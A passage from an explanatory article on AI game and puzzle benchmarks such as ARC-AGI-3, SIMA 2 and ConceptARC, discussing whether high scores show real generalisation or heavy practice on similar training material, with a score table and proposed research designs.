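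Faisal reports that Tufa Labs also won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56 percent. These scores come from different games and conditions than the commercial models' scores, but they show that a high score on hidden games does not require a company's private system or the largest model.

### Larger games

The ARC-AGI-3 games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize accepts that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

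Google DeepMind trained SIMA 2 (2025) on a range of commercial 3D games and tested it in two others with more complicated worlds, the Viking survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 is based on the Gemini language model, sees what a human player would see, and follows instructions by operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It completed considerably more tasks in the two test games than its predecessor, which did not use Gemini to reason about its goals. As an example of transfer, DeepMind says that SIMA 2 can apply what it learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another.

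Minecraft is a weak test of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar game. The agent had not practised it, but its language model, Gemini, learned from text, and people have written an enormous amount about Minecraft. A similar doubt applies to Slay the Spire 2, a game that OpenAI mentions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one of the game's randomised challenges, although the game came out after the model's training data ended. That data could not have covered the sequel's new features, but it could have included a great deal about the original.

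### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A correct answer does not show which rule produced it. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues have studied this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the ARC format, where the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC has several puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

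In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule in words as well as give the answer. When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface patterns more often than people's did and stated the intended concept less often. When the models received the grids as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply. Many of their stated rules were still the intended ones, but the models had trouble applying them.

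Suppose a puzzle's rule is to keep the object inside the ring, and in every example that object is also the smallest. A model that keeps the smallest object gets full marks without using the concept of being inside.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. A model's stated rule may differ from the one it uses. Also, "the smallest object" fits those examples as well as the intended rule does. As with the coin and the wall, telling the two rules apart requires a new case, such as a puzzle with a large object inside the ring and a small one outside.

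The models in that study date from 2025 and are much weaker than Astra, so their rate of unintended rules is weak evidence about current models, though the method is still useful. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is less likely to result from lucky misunderstandings than a correct answer to a single puzzle, because a wrong theory that works on one level will usually cause problems on a later one. But the score alone doesn't show how often Astra's theories were the ones the designers intended.

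### Wide application or vast acquisition?

Shanahan and Mitchell's argument concerns the difference between what an agent learned from and what it can handle. We know what an agent learned from if it was trained only in a simulated arena. A language model learned from much of the internet and from an undisclosed amount of practice on tasks that its developer generated. If it solves a new game, its concepts might apply far beyond its experience, or its experience might be so large that it includes the game or something similar. The comparison with children had the same weakness, except that in that case the children had the vast, unrecorded experience.

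*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a company could get high scores on hidden puzzles without a model that generalises far. The company asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that any hidden puzzle resembles one of them. The model can then solve the hidden puzzles with little adaptation, even though it has not memorised them.

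The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier sets of puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, also concludes that the reasoning of the best models is still limited by what their knowledge covers.

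Dense practice can cover the combination of mechanics in a game that the model has never seen. Suppose that games are built from 40 basic mechanics, such as sliding, mirroring or pushing, and that each game combines three of them. There are 9,880 possible combinations, so a model trained on a million randomly generated games would practise each one about 100 times on average. Even if a designer made a new game by hand and kept it secret, the model could already have practised its combination. If each game combined six mechanics, there would be about 3.8 million combinations, and a million games could cover at most about a quarter of them.

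The scores on the old and new tests seem at first to support this suspicion. These are from ARC Prize's list, where ARC-AGI-2 is the set of still puzzles from 2025:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.81% |

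Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are two points apart on the puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. If both had learned to solve puzzles through a general ability to form abstractions, you might expect them to be closer on the games. Heavy practice on puzzles would explain the difference, but so would other factors, because the games also require exploration and a long memory, and scores depend heavily on the harness. For example, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent, but it reached 95 percent on the public games with the Schema harness.

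The rise from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent within six months is equally hard to interpret. Once the test existed, companies had a strong reason to train their models on similar games. Like the puzzles, such games are easy to generate in large numbers, and winning a level provides automatic feedback. OpenAI has not published what Astra trained on, so nobody outside the company can rule out that it practised on such games. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games without new training. At least part of the low scores in spring came from the harness, so the models' real progress was less abrupt than the rise in official scores.

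A model that succeeds at games that are both new and hidden cannot have memorised the solutions, and it has shown that it can work out a particular game's rules and aim by playing it. Agents in the 2019 Animal-AI competition had less to work out, because they already knew that green fruit was good. But keeping a game hidden does not establish how much it differs from the most similar material in the training data, since even a new game can closely resemble thousands of others.

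Researchers outside the companies could learn more by designing games that look misleadingly like familiar ones. They could build pairs of games with identical rules, where one looks like Breakout and the other doesn't resemble any familiar game. A model that relies on familiar games should need more actions on the one that looks like Breakout, as GPT-5.5 apparently did in the game about keys, while a model that works out the rules from what happens should do about equally well on both. Researchers could also increase the number of mechanics in each game. If performance depends on having practised the combination of mechanics, it should fall steeply once there are too many combinations to practise.

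The cleanest approach is to train a model on data that are completely known. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that its developers trained from scratch and that scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is far below the 91.25 percent of the competition's winner, but because the developers know all the data the model was trained on, they can compare each test puzzle they have access to with the most similar training puzzle, and check whether the model still succeeds when the two are less alike.
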